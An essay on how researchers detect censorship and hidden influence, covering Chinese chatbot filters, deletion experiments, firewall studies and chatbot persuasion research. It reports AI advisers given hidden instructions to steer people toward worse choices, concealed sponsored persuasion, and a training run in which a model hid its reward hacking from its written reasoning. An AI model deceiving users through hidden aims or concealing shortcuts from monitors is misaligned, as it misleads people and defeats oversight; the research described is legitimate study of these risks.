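Software that sorts or censors text leaves different traces from an office full of commenters, including the material developers use to build it. One example is the leaked dataset of 133,000 items that Global Voices described. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found it in early 2025 on an unprotected server linked to Baidu. An early analysis by the China Media Project (2025) describes a large collection of articles, each with the same instruction telling a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and assign the article to a category.

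The instruction gave the highest priority to military information, social developments and current affairs. Social developments covered social problems, disputes over livelihoods and emergencies, and the articles in that category included advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. When researchers pasted the instruction and an article into Baidu's chatbot, it returned a category in a format other programs could read. The instruction evidently worked, and anyone who found it could test it.

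The data show that somebody was using language models to sort news for "public opinion monitoring", the Chinese term for tracking and managing online discussion, but not what happened to an article after it was sorted. Some of the items were harmless or favourable to the government, so a high-priority label can't simply have meant "delete". The China Media Project also couldn't confirm that the data belonged to Baidu or that regulators had chosen the categories. Responsibility was much easier to establish for the Zhanggong emails, which had named senders and recipients.

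A censoring system can also expose itself while it is running. A chatbot's server normally sends an answer to the user's browser in small pieces, so the user can start reading before the model has finished. A filter that checks the answer as the model writes it may act only after the server has sent most of the text. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues used this in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (March 2025). They put 80 sensitive questions, each in English and in two forms of written Chinese, to Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, and ran each test five times. A program typed the questions into the ordinary web pages, and the team decrypted the traffic reaching its own computers to compare what each server had sent with what the page displayed.

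In one case, Qwen was asked who the leader of China was. The server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user would have seen only a warning about inappropriate content. The blocked answers that DeepSeek and Qwen sent were, on average, nearly as long as their normal ones. Baidu-Chat sent complete answers, and its web page then hid most of the text. Some filters acted after the chatbot had searched the web and the browser had received the list of links.

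Evidence like this rules out the most common innocent explanation for a missing answer, that the model didn't know it, because it shows that the model produced the answer and another program removed it. The traffic could also reveal whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a separate filter. Users couldn't tell which from DeepSeek's web page, but the hidden messages included the label "content_filter" when it turned down a question. None of this identified who had ordered the filtering.

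Some of the failures were visible without any technical skill. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi sometimes displayed part of an answer and then replaced it with an error message, which any user could photograph. Answer filtering was also inconsistent. Of the 349 questions whose answers the services blocked at least once, they blocked only 29 in all five runs, so asking again often produced a different result.

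Filters that checked the question first were much harder to examine, because they stopped the process before the model wrote an answer that could leak. Four of the services applied these filters consistently, including to a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The team worked from a university network and from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so the results may not match what users in mainland China receive.

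Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, so observers can also compare the two. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, the audit of DeepSeek, used these steps to look for omissions. It asked the model to comment on each of 646 topics taken from an archive of articles censored in China. Only 12 requests produced an error or a blank reply. In another 72 cases, about 11%, the reasoning mentioned the topic's keywords but the final answer contained none of them. This didn't happen with any of the 20 comparison topics, which included global warming and the assassination of the Japanese politician Shinzo Abe.

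In a second test, the auditors gave the written reasoning to another DeepSeek model and treated its reply as the answer the reasoning should have led to. In 52 cases on topics about specific events, the word "transparency" appeared in the reconstructed answer but not the real one. On broader topics, the real answers more often used words such as "innovation", which are common in the *People's Daily*.

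These differences are suggestive, but two models may word an answer differently for reasons unrelated to politics, and 20 mostly foreign topics are a small sample for judging normal variation. The method can also miss slant present in both the reasoning and the answer. The auditors suspected this for historical subjects, where the real and reconstructed answers were very similar even though the first test had flagged about a quarter of the topics.

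The most direct evidence is the instruction itself. In February 2025, a user of the social network X published screenshots of the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to VentureBeat, the prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change, blamed an employee who made it without asking anyone, and denied that Musk was involved. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that the company's code reviewers had missed it. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

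In this case, users learned that a restriction existed and exactly what it covered. The company's confirmation mattered because a chatbot can misreport its own instructions. The public had only xAI's word on who was responsible. If Babuschkin's account is right, one person acting without orders from above was able to change what a chatbot would tell all its users about two powerful men.

### Would fewer staff mean fewer leaks?

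The Zhanggong emails existed because people had to prove that they had done their work. A program that writes comments wouldn't need to report its work for credit, and it wouldn't tell friends about it. Using fewer people could make leaks much less likely. If each worker had a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking something in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 63% with 10,000 workers and 1% with 100.

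That comparison exaggerates the benefit to the regime, because the remaining staff would know more. Each Zhanggong commenter saw a few assignments in one of China's 2,862 county-level areas, whereas an engineer who maintains a national system might be able to copy all of its rules. Records can also leak by accident. Automated systems rely on instructions, labelled examples, test results and logs, and one badly configured server can expose many of them at once, as the 2025 database did.

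Censorship is not yet fully automated either. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese companies use AI for a first scan and leave ambiguous cases to human reviewers. People also still build, sell and buy automated censorship systems, and their documents can leak. Carnegie describes how the research group InterSecLab analyzed leaked material about China's exports of censorship technology and found that the system used AI at several layers.

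### Which leaks a careful operator would close

Most of the software leaks came from choices that an operator could reverse, some of them at almost no cost.

| Source of the leak | How an operator could close it | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected database | Restrict access to the server | Almost none |
| Full answers hidden by the web page | Remove the text before it leaves the server | Very little |
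| Answers cut off partway through | Check the whole answer before sending any of it | Users wait longer for every answer |
| Written reasoning | Hide it, or train the model to keep sensitive subjects out of it | Developers may lose a way of checking their own model |
| Readable system prompt | Keep it secret, or train the rule into the model | Training makes the rule slower to change |

xAI had left its prompt readable on purpose. Windows Central quotes the company as explaining that users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. A regime would have no such reason, so the Grok case says little about how often users could expose a prompt whose owner wanted to hide it.

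Written reasoning may stop being useful even if it remains visible. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which pressure against "reward hacking", or taking shortcuts to get a good score, also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

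The experiment was about shortcuts, but the same kind of training could affect censorship. If a developer penalised a model for mentioning a massacre in its reasoning, the model might still avoid the subject in its answers but no longer leave a written trace of doing so. The comparison that exposed DeepSeek's omissions would then reveal nothing. A developer could produce this result without intending to hide anything, since the pressure in Google's example was not aimed at concealment.

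Publishing a leak also shows the operator what to fix. All five chatbot services that Ablove and colleagues studied have changed since January 2025. Someone who repeated the tests today might find that blocked answers no longer reached the browser, but they would not know whether the company had stopped filtering its answers or had moved the filter somewhere they couldn't see it.

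## Deleted posts and planted posts

Researchers can study deletion without a leak, because most deleted social media posts were briefly public. They can save copies of posts and check later which have been deleted, or plant their own posts and see what happens to them. The team that analysed the Zhanggong emails had already used both methods in China.

### Saving posts before the censors reach them

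For their 2013 study, King and colleagues built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, mainly blogs and local discussion forums. The censors read posts by hand, so the system could usually save a post before they got to it. Computers around the world, including some inside China, then revisited each address to see whether the post was still up. The main collection covered six months of 2011, and later rounds brought the total to 11,382,221 posts.

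Censored pages were easy to distinguish from pages lost to ordinary faults because they carried a notice that the page had been deleted or was under investigation. Censors removed about 13% of all posts, most of them within 24 hours.

The team chose 85 topics, ranging from an online video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and ranked them in advance by political sensitivity. The ranking was a poor predictor of censorship, since censors removed 24% of posts on the topics ranked most sensitive and 16% of posts on those ranked least sensitive.

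Timing mattered much more. Online discussion of a topic tends to run at a steady level and then jump when something happens. King and colleagues call such a jump a volume burst. Their test for bursts was nearly equivalent to finding days when the number of posts was more than three standard deviations above the topic's usual level. They found 87 bursts and traced each to an event. Two people then independently sorted the events into five categories and agreed on 86 of the 87.

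For each burst, the researchers took the percentage of posts that censors deleted during it and subtracted the percentage they deleted on the same topic at other times. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with collective-action potential, such as the protests in Inner Mongolia after a coal truck killed a herder. It averaged −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which censors deleted heavily whether or not there was a burst.

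To see whether a post's opinion mattered, the team looked at three clear cases: Ai Weiwei's arrest, the Inner Mongolia protests, and bombings in Fuzhou by a man angry about the demolition of his home. Censors removed about 80% of the posts that took a side, whether they supported the government or criticised it. On three policy topics, including the one-child policy, they removed about 10% of both kinds. They deleted a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's efforts to compensate people who lost their homes, but left up one that accused the Communist Party of breaking its promise of democracy and said that political reform had stopped after Tiananmen.

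King and colleagues suggest that censors delete praise because it is much easier to decide that an event is dangerous and remove everything about it than to judge each post. Censors would often disagree about whether a particular post might bring people onto the streets. An event doesn't have to be political to be treated this way. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province, and censors removed many of the posts about the rumour.

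### Posts that never appear

Saving published posts has a serious weakness because many websites check posts before publishing them. *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014) describes five possible outcomes for a post, and the 2013 data covered only three of them.

| What happens to the post | What its author sees | What someone watching the site sees |
|---|---|---|
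| The site publishes it and leaves it up | The post | The post |
| The site publishes it, then a censor removes it | A deletion notice | The post, then the notice |
| The site holds it for review, then publishes it | Usually a message that it is under review, then the post | The post, but not the delay |
| The site holds it for review, then deletes it | Usually a message that it is under review | Nothing |
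| The site has blocked the account | An error message | Nothing |

Suppose people submit 1,000 posts criticising a mayor and 1,000 praising him. A filter blocks 500 of the critical posts and 100 of the favourable ones before publication, and censors later delete 10% of each kind that the site has published. Overall, the system blocks or deletes 55% of the critical posts and 19% of the favourable ones. But an observer who sees only published posts would see 10% of each kind disappear and conclude that the censors don't mind criticism.

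Researchers can solve this by submitting the posts themselves, so they know about every post that goes missing. In 2013, the team opened two accounts on each of 100 sites (97 leading blog sites and the three largest microblogs). Native speakers wrote 1,200 different posts modelled on real ones. Some were about current events with collective-action potential, including a village protest over farmland that officials had taken for a golf course. Others were about events without that potential, such as the investigation of a provincial vice-governor. Each event had both supportive and critical posts.

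The same people wrote every type of post, using the same keywords, and the researchers randomly assigned the posts to accounts. Differences in treatment would therefore come from a post's subject or opinion rather than the writer's style or the account's history.

Writing about a collective-action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post was supportive or critical made no consistent difference. Censors removed slightly more of the supportive posts for six of the twelve events and slightly more of the critical ones for the other six, and only one of these gaps was statistically significant. The censors seemed to care specifically about crowds on the mainland, since posts about a large protest in Hong Kong, or about a campaign that had spread online, were no more likely to be removed than posts about ordinary news.

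### What the filters caught

The researchers also wanted to know how the censoring worked, but interviewing censors is risky. So they set up their own social media site in China, closed it to the public, and bought the software that other sites used. The supplier's support staff explained how to satisfy the government and recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From that ratio, the researchers estimated that social media companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors.

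The software could hold posts for review because of the words in them, the user's internet address or the user's earlier posts, among other things. Site owners could also decide whether to tell users that a post was under review.

In the experiment, 66 of the 100 sites held at least some posts for review. They held 40% of all the team's submissions, and 63% of the held posts never appeared. About a quarter of all submissions therefore never became public, and a study of published posts would have missed them.

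The filters held many posts for review but selected them poorly. They were only slightly more likely to hold posts about collective-action events than other posts, and if anything they held more favourable posts than critical ones. The team compared held posts with published ones to identify the words that had probably triggered the review, which included "masses", "go on the streets" and "corruption". Posts praising the government's campaign against corruption used the word "corruption" more often than critical posts did, so the filters delayed more of them.

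Government-run sites held back the most posts. King and colleagues suggest this is because a government employee who lets a dangerous post through can lose their job at once, whereas private sites want as many posts as possible to attract users.

The crudeness of the filters supports the 2013 findings. The filters stopped many posts, but the experiment showed that they accounted for almost none of the difference in censorship between collective-action events and other events. That difference came from people reading posts one by one. China Books Review's *Censors Life* (2026) describes the same division of labour at Weibo, where the system automatically blocked phrases such as "Tiananmen massacre" and highlighted milder words, such as "government", for a censor to check.

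A modern filter might not be so crude. The researchers wrote in 2013 that no automated method came close to the accuracy of the human censors. Language models can now sort text by its meaning, and the leaked dataset linked to Baidu contains an instruction for one to do so. If a filter could recognise a post about a protest as well as a person can, a site could block nearly all such posts before publication. Few would be left to delete, so censorship would appear to fall to someone who tracked deletions, even though it had become more effective.

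### Do censors really tolerate criticism?

In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) question how far the collective-action finding extends. They point out that many posts in the 2013 sample coincided with official campaigns asking the public to comment on policy proposals. The government may therefore have invited some of the criticism that censors left alone, and it might still suppress criticism it did not ask for. Gueorguiev and Malesky reanalysed the data, studied censorship directives, and concluded that the evidence supports "a more conservative version" of the thesis.

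The experiment only partly answers this objection. Some of its critical posts were about scandals, not policy proposals open for comment. But the researchers wrote only about events that people were already discussing widely online, so the experiment couldn't include subjects that censors had completely suppressed.

The evidence about criticism of top leaders is weaker still. In December 2013, President Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant, and people online used the visit to argue about corruption, house prices and the absence of elections. The team collected 82,280 posts and estimated that censors removed 18% of those critical of Xi and 14% of those supporting him. The margins of error overlap, but they are wide enough to hide a modest difference. The test also used only published posts, so it would have missed any insults that filters had blocked.

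*Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of what determines media censorship in China, cites research arguing that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens the regime's legitimacy. That could explain some censorship that the potential for collective action doesn't. One possible example is the phrase "Tiananmen massacre", which Weibo's system blocked even though it recalls a 1989 protest without calling for a new one.

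Censors also left up many posts about protests, which the collective-action finding might seem to rule out. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017) searched 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 by keyword. They found more than 2.5 million matches for protests and 382,000 for riots and other violent conflicts. When they read samples of the matches for different kinds of collective action, only about a third to a half actually concerned such events. Even so, hundreds of thousands of posts about protests had stayed up long enough for a company to download them.

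These results conflict less than they seem to. The 2013 study excluded Weibo and similar services, and the experiment included only three of them. The deletion rate also started low, so a rise of 27 percentage points would still leave most posts in an average burst undeleted.

The posts that survived were mostly commentary. For a later article, *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) read a random sample of 1,000 posts about protests. Only 15 called for action, and two gave a time and place. Another 164 discussed the causes of a protest, and users had forwarded those posts 3,389 times. This suggests that censors removed practical information about organising and left much of the rest, although users may also have avoided posting such details. Leaving the commentary up had a drawback for the government. Qin and colleagues estimate that, because of Weibo,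 a protest in one city raised the chance of another elsewhere within two days by 34% relative to the average.

Some posts may survive for reasons unrelated to what the government wanted. Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, analysed leaked documents from Weibo's owner, Sina, and found that the company had disobeyed 16% of the government's directives, mainly because it feared censoring more strictly than its competitor Tencent. An outsider counting deletions would have mistaken this commercial decision for official tolerance.

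A post that stays up also doesn't show that its author is safe, because companies report certain users to the government. *Who not what* (Gallagher and Miller, 2021) found from leaked company documents that these reports depended more on who was posting than on what they said. The main targets were influential people outside the party. This is consistent with the experiment, which measured what happened to posts from new accounts with no following, but it means that deletions reveal only one part of the system.

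The experiment remains the best evidence on what censors removed, because the researchers controlled the posts and knew about all of them. It supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that in 2013 mentioning a current protest greatly increased the risk of censorship, while ordinary criticism of policies and officials did not. Controls have tightened since then, and chatbots may not follow the same rule. King and colleagues also found no evidence of whether somebody had laid down the censors' rule or it had emerged from many separate decisions.

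### When there is nothing to save

An observer can track deletions only if posts are publicly visible for a while and the observer can keep copies beyond the censors' reach. Even on Weibo, that period was short. According to research that Qin and colleagues cite, 30% of deletions happened within half an hour of posting and 90% within a day. In their 2024 article, Qin and colleagues estimated that downloading a user's posts once a day would have only a 23% chance of catching a post that was later censored. If the site checks every post before publishing it, the chance falls to zero.

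Planted posts work as a test even if they never appear publicly, because the researcher already has the text. They can also expose a site that shows a post only to its author, since a friend who looks for the post from another account won't find it. Two citizens could run this test without any outside reference, though it would be risky if the post was about a protest. A more careful system could defeat them by showing the post to the author's friends and hiding it from strangers. The author would then get few replies, as most uncensored posts do.

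Neither method works if a post is never written. Suppose people would publish 1,000 posts about a subject and censors would delete 100 of them. If an AI writing assistant persuaded people not to write 90 of those 100, the site would publish 910 posts and censors would delete ten. The measured deletion rate would fall from 10% to about 1%, although the same 100 posts would be missing.

Chatbots' answers are also hard to track, since only the person who asked can see them. That person can take a screenshot, which the regime may be unable to delete, but if the chatbot left out a massacre, the screenshot will leave it out too. Users can also plant questions, much as the researchers planted posts. But the researchers had written the posts and knew exactly what should appear on the site, whereas a user doesn't know what the chatbot would have answered without the restriction.

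## Do people inside notice? Field experiments, sudden shocks and surveys

Every method described so far depends on somebody suspecting control and looking for it. Most people under an information control regime aren't researchers. Experiments and surveys can partly show whether they would look, and whether they would notice anything without looking.

### Free access to an uncensored internet

Chen and Yang (2018) ran the most thorough test, a field experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, described in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. Among students without a way around the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, they randomly chose some to receive a free 18-month subscription to software that bypasses it. The software normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. The other students remained under ordinary censorship. A Stanford summary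 of the published study, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, gives a smaller sample of roughly 1,400.

The researchers also spent four months encouraging a random subset of the students with the software to read foreign news. They first sent newsletters that introduced blocked websites and pointed out that Chinese and foreign outlets often report sensitive events differently. They then gave four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for answers that students could find within minutes through the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. The researchers logged visits to foreign websites, with the students' knowledge, and surveyed everyone repeatedly.

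Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students never used the software, and according to SCCEI, fewer than 5% of those who received no encouragement used it to read foreign news.

Chen and Yang doubt that fear kept the students away from foreign news. About 77% of the men and 62% of the women used the software to view pornography at least once, even though they knew the researchers were logging their activity. This is weak evidence, since someone may risk embarrassment and still avoid political trouble. The encouraged students' behavior is stronger evidence. Their reading of the *New York Times* Chinese edition rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept visiting foreign news sites after the payments stopped. If fear had been keeping them away, a few small payments would probably not have removed it for good. When the free subscription ended, about 23%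 of the newly exposed students paid to continue. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated what the blocked news was worth to them.

Reading uncensored information changed the students' beliefs. SCCEI reports that newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong, trusted the Chinese government 21.3% less, and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate study abroad. They also became more suspicious of domestic media. Across all measured outcomes, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile. The effect was largest for students with few other sources of uncensored information.

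Some students received the newsletters and quizzes without the software, so they read that domestic and foreign reports often differed but couldn't open the foreign ones. They remained similar in almost every respect to the students who had received nothing. A general warning that the news was incomplete had little effect on them when they couldn't see what was missing.

Students who saw censored news told others, but too few for it to keep spreading. When a student regularly read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. For news to keep spreading, each person who learns it must inform at least one other on average. If a student had three roommates, an effect of that size on each would produce only about 0.4 newly informed people. Students also talk to people outside their rooms, whom the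 experiment didn't cover, so the true figure could be higher. But Chen and Yang's own model also suggests that the spread was limited. Students who already had circumvention software tended to know one another, so much of what they passed on reached people who could have read it themselves.

The model also suggests that this stability is fragile. If every student received both the software and the encouragement, enough of them would start reading blocked news for it to reach the whole student population. The firewall therefore worked largely because few people wanted to get around it, and they didn't want to because they had never seen what it blocked.

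### When control becomes visible

On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. Millions of people used it daily and could hardly fail to notice that it had been taken away. According to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*, members of one online forum were soon posting several guides to circumvention software every minute.

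William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts used China's block of Instagram as a natural experiment. They collected 419,279 Instagram posts geotagged in mainland China from the weeks before and after the block. Anyone who posted from the mainland after the block must have been bypassing the firewall. Lantern, a digest of censorship research, summarises the results. About 53% of previously active users kept their access, an estimated 8 to 16 million people. New Twitter accounts in mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block, although Twitter had been unavailable there for years.

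Around 80% of the first accounts the newcomers followed on Twitter were about entertainment or sport, but within two days they were discussing Hong Kong about as often as established users. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages about Tiananmen Square also jumped, according to an Open Technology Fund interview about the study. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People get a tool to keep up an old habit, and it also gives them access to everything else the government has blocked.

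This seems to contradict the Beijing experiment, where students with a similar tool ignored the news. Part of the explanation is that Twitter had so few users in China that even a sevenfold rise in new accounts involved only a tiny share of the people who had used Instagram. The new users had also chosen to join a network where others were discussing an ongoing protest, whereas the students would have had to seek out a newspaper. Neither study suggests that most people who can get around censorship look for censored political information.

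Instagram users who tag their location aren't a random sample, so Hobbs and Roberts checked the pattern against app downloads and Wikipedia traffic. The Instagram data also don't show how much people understood about the censorship. Somebody who downloaded software to reach friends' photographs had noticed one block, but may not have noticed how the rest of their news was filtered.

The contrast with Google is still informative because many Gmail users had taken its slowness for a technical fault and drifted to Chinese providers, whereas Instagram disappeared at once and had no equally good substitute. The Beijing students reacted in the same way on a smaller scale. When the government blocked *The Economist* in April 2016, those who realised it was blocked spent significantly more time reading it.

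A crisis can have a similar effect without any new censorship. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the pandemic led more people to bypass the firewall. They had an urgent reason to follow the news, and doing so also exposed them to sensitive subjects unrelated to the virus.

In 1989, many East Germans could receive West German television, which was reporting that their fellow citizens were leaving the country in large numbers, while state television censored and distorted the story. In *Sometimes Less is More*, Gläßel and Paula (2019) compared weekly surveys of how viewers rated East German television with daily records of West German news programmes. They found that viewers disapproved of the censored coverage when West German reports exposed it as false. They argue that this exposure contributed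 to the anger that preceded the revolution.

People weren't randomly assigned to watch Western news, so the study relies on differences in what the broadcasts contained, during weeks when much else was changing. Rating a television programme poorly is also very different from deciding to protest. Still, the result fits the Beijing experiment well. East Germans had long known in general terms that the party steered their media, but they reacted to a particular falsehood about something important, which they could check on another channel.

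Contradictory evidence doesn't always lead people to the right answer, however. Chen and Yang cite research in which Chinese citizens struggled to interpret information about air pollution when state media and uncensored sources disagreed. People who see conflicting reports may trust neither.

### Asking people what they know

Surveys could in principle measure awareness directly. Nearly all the students in Chen and Yang's experiment already understood what circumvention software was for, and most had heard of it or knew someone who used it. Chen and Yang describe citizens as moderately aware of censorship but unable to correct fully for its effect on their beliefs. University students in the capital are probably better informed than most people, so awareness elsewhere may be lower.

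The Beijing students knew that a firewall existed but still undervalued what was behind it. This gap between awareness and correction matters because the theoretical models assume that citizens draw the right inference from a missing report. Chen and Yang cite a 2017 laboratory study by the economist Benjamin Enke, in which participants formed biased beliefs because they neglected what the available information left out. That result is closer to the rival assumption, that people take what they receive more or less at face value.

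Survey answers about censorship are hard to trust, though, because respondents may be afraid to answer honestly. Many of the known government commenters from Zhanggong didn't admit to the work, even in private messages.

Researchers can reduce this fear with a list experiment. They give half of the respondents, chosen at random, four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "the government hides important news from people like me". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 50% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although no respondent has revealed whether they do. If only 30% agree when an interviewer asks outright, the difference suggests that 20% of people are hiding their view.

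This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and typical variation in the answers, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, roughly three times that of a direct question. The protection also fails for anyone who agrees with all five statements, because that answer reveals that they agree with the sensitive one. And the method estimates only how many people hold a view, so a suspicious citizen can't use it to find out which neighbours share it.

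Chen and Yang measured what students did as well as what they said. Students paid their own money to keep their access, and earned more for accurate economic forecasts. Pretending would therefore have cost them money, but these measures are weaker evidence of what people understand.

People also report noticing things that weren't there. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants discussed public policy with a chatbot. The researchers showed 509 of them no label identifying it as AI, yet 150 (29.5%) later said they had seen one. Nearly all of them knew they were talking to a chatbot, so they may have inferred the label from that. If 30% of people in a survey said they had noticed censorship, we couldn't interpret that figure without a comparison group who had experienced none.

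### Advisers with a hidden aim

Experiments with chatbots can provide that comparison, because the researchers decide which participants receive honest advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 233 people to one of three AI advisers. The first tried to help, the second had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and the third had the same instruction and a set of established psychological tactics. Each person considered three hypothetical problems, which were either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as handling a quarrel with a friend). For each problem, they rated four options before and after the conversation. The researchers had designed one of the options to be the best.

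*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a revised version in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports its main result, that the two manipulative advisers multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight. The share of people preferring it would rise by a smaller factor. If 10% would have preferred it with an honest adviser, a fivefold rise in the odds would bring the share to 36%, and an eightfold rise to 47%.

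Most people still called these advisers helpful. On the financial problems, the share was 87% for the adviser with only a hidden aim and 79% for the one with added tactics, compared with 97.5% for the honest adviser. On the emotional problems, the adviser with only a hidden aim scored almost as well as the honest one.

People may find an adviser helpful even if they suspect it has a hidden motive, so a helpful rating doesn't prove that they noticed nothing. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they suspected a hidden motive, but some mentioned one anyway. On the financial problems, nobody with the honest adviser mentioned one, compared with 13% of those with the simple manipulator and 29% of those with the manipulator that used tactics. The tactics made the adviser easier to spot but no better at changing people's choices. With about 39 people in each group, though, the difference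 between 13% and 29% is only six people. The problems were also imaginary, and people might be more careful with their own money.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a larger test with a real choice. They secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to pick a book to receive. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

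| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

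Only 22.3% of people reported any bias when the chatbot persuaded openly, and 14.6% did when it hid its intent. Some of those reports were probably guesses, since the published scores imply that about 10% reported bias even when the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first. But when the chatbot hid its intent, 68% of the books that suspicious participants named were sponsored, compared with the 20% expected by chance, so some of them had detected a real pattern.

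The chatbot had about half as much influence when it hid its aim to persuade. A person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Open persuasion raised that rate by about 41 percentage points, and concealed persuasion raised it by about 21.

Disclosing the sponsorship after people had chosen a book made little difference. They could exchange their book for a dollar, and when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share keeping their book fell by only about five points. Advance warnings have had mixed results. The labels in the book experiment didn't significantly reduce persuasion. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found that a chatbot promoting the worse of two investment funds cut the share of people choosing the better one by 29.3 points, and that presenting the chatbot as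 the tool of a bank with a declared interest didn't weaken the effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, however, reports that disclosing an intent to persuade did reduce persuasion.

People also cannot rely on how an exchange feels. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants who heard arguments for the theory rated the chatbot as more informative than those who heard arguments against it. A later correction reversed the chatbot's effect, but only someone who knew what the chatbot had been doing could provide that correction.

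The influence may not look like advice. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments with more than 2,500 people in which biased writing suggestions shifted their views on subjects such as the death penalty. Participants were unaware of the influence, and warning them didn't stop it. Practice at spotting hidden influence may not help much either. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people who examined chatbot replies identified concealed sales goals with only 56% and 66% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

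### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

Participants in these experiments knew they were talking to software. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment on people who didn't know. They used AI-powered accounts to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people share an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone who finds a reply persuasive can award it a "delta".

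According to the team's draft abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. Some replies used only the post. For others, a language model first inferred the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time and the generic ones 17%, compared with 3% for human commenters. The draft also states that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

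The experiment caused an outcry when it became public in April 2025. The forum's members had not consented, and its rules banned undisclosed AI. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, among others. The moderators called it psychological manipulation, and Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

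The researchers replied that they had ethics approval and that the benefits of studying the threat outweighed the risks. They had checked each comment for harmful content before posting it and planned to tell the community afterwards. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but warned the lead researcher. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee had recommended changes and its decisions weren't legally binding. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish, and that the university promised stricter review.

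The results therefore rest on a draft that never went through peer review. The team excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because somebody had deleted them. If people were more likely to delete a post after an unconvincing discussion, this would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. Users may also have had suspicions they didn't voice, so the claim that nobody raised concerns doesn't show that nobody noticed. Even so, Lee said that neither Reddit nor the moderators had known about the work in advance, and the public learned what the accounts had been doing through disclosure.

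### What a gradual, tailored system could avoid

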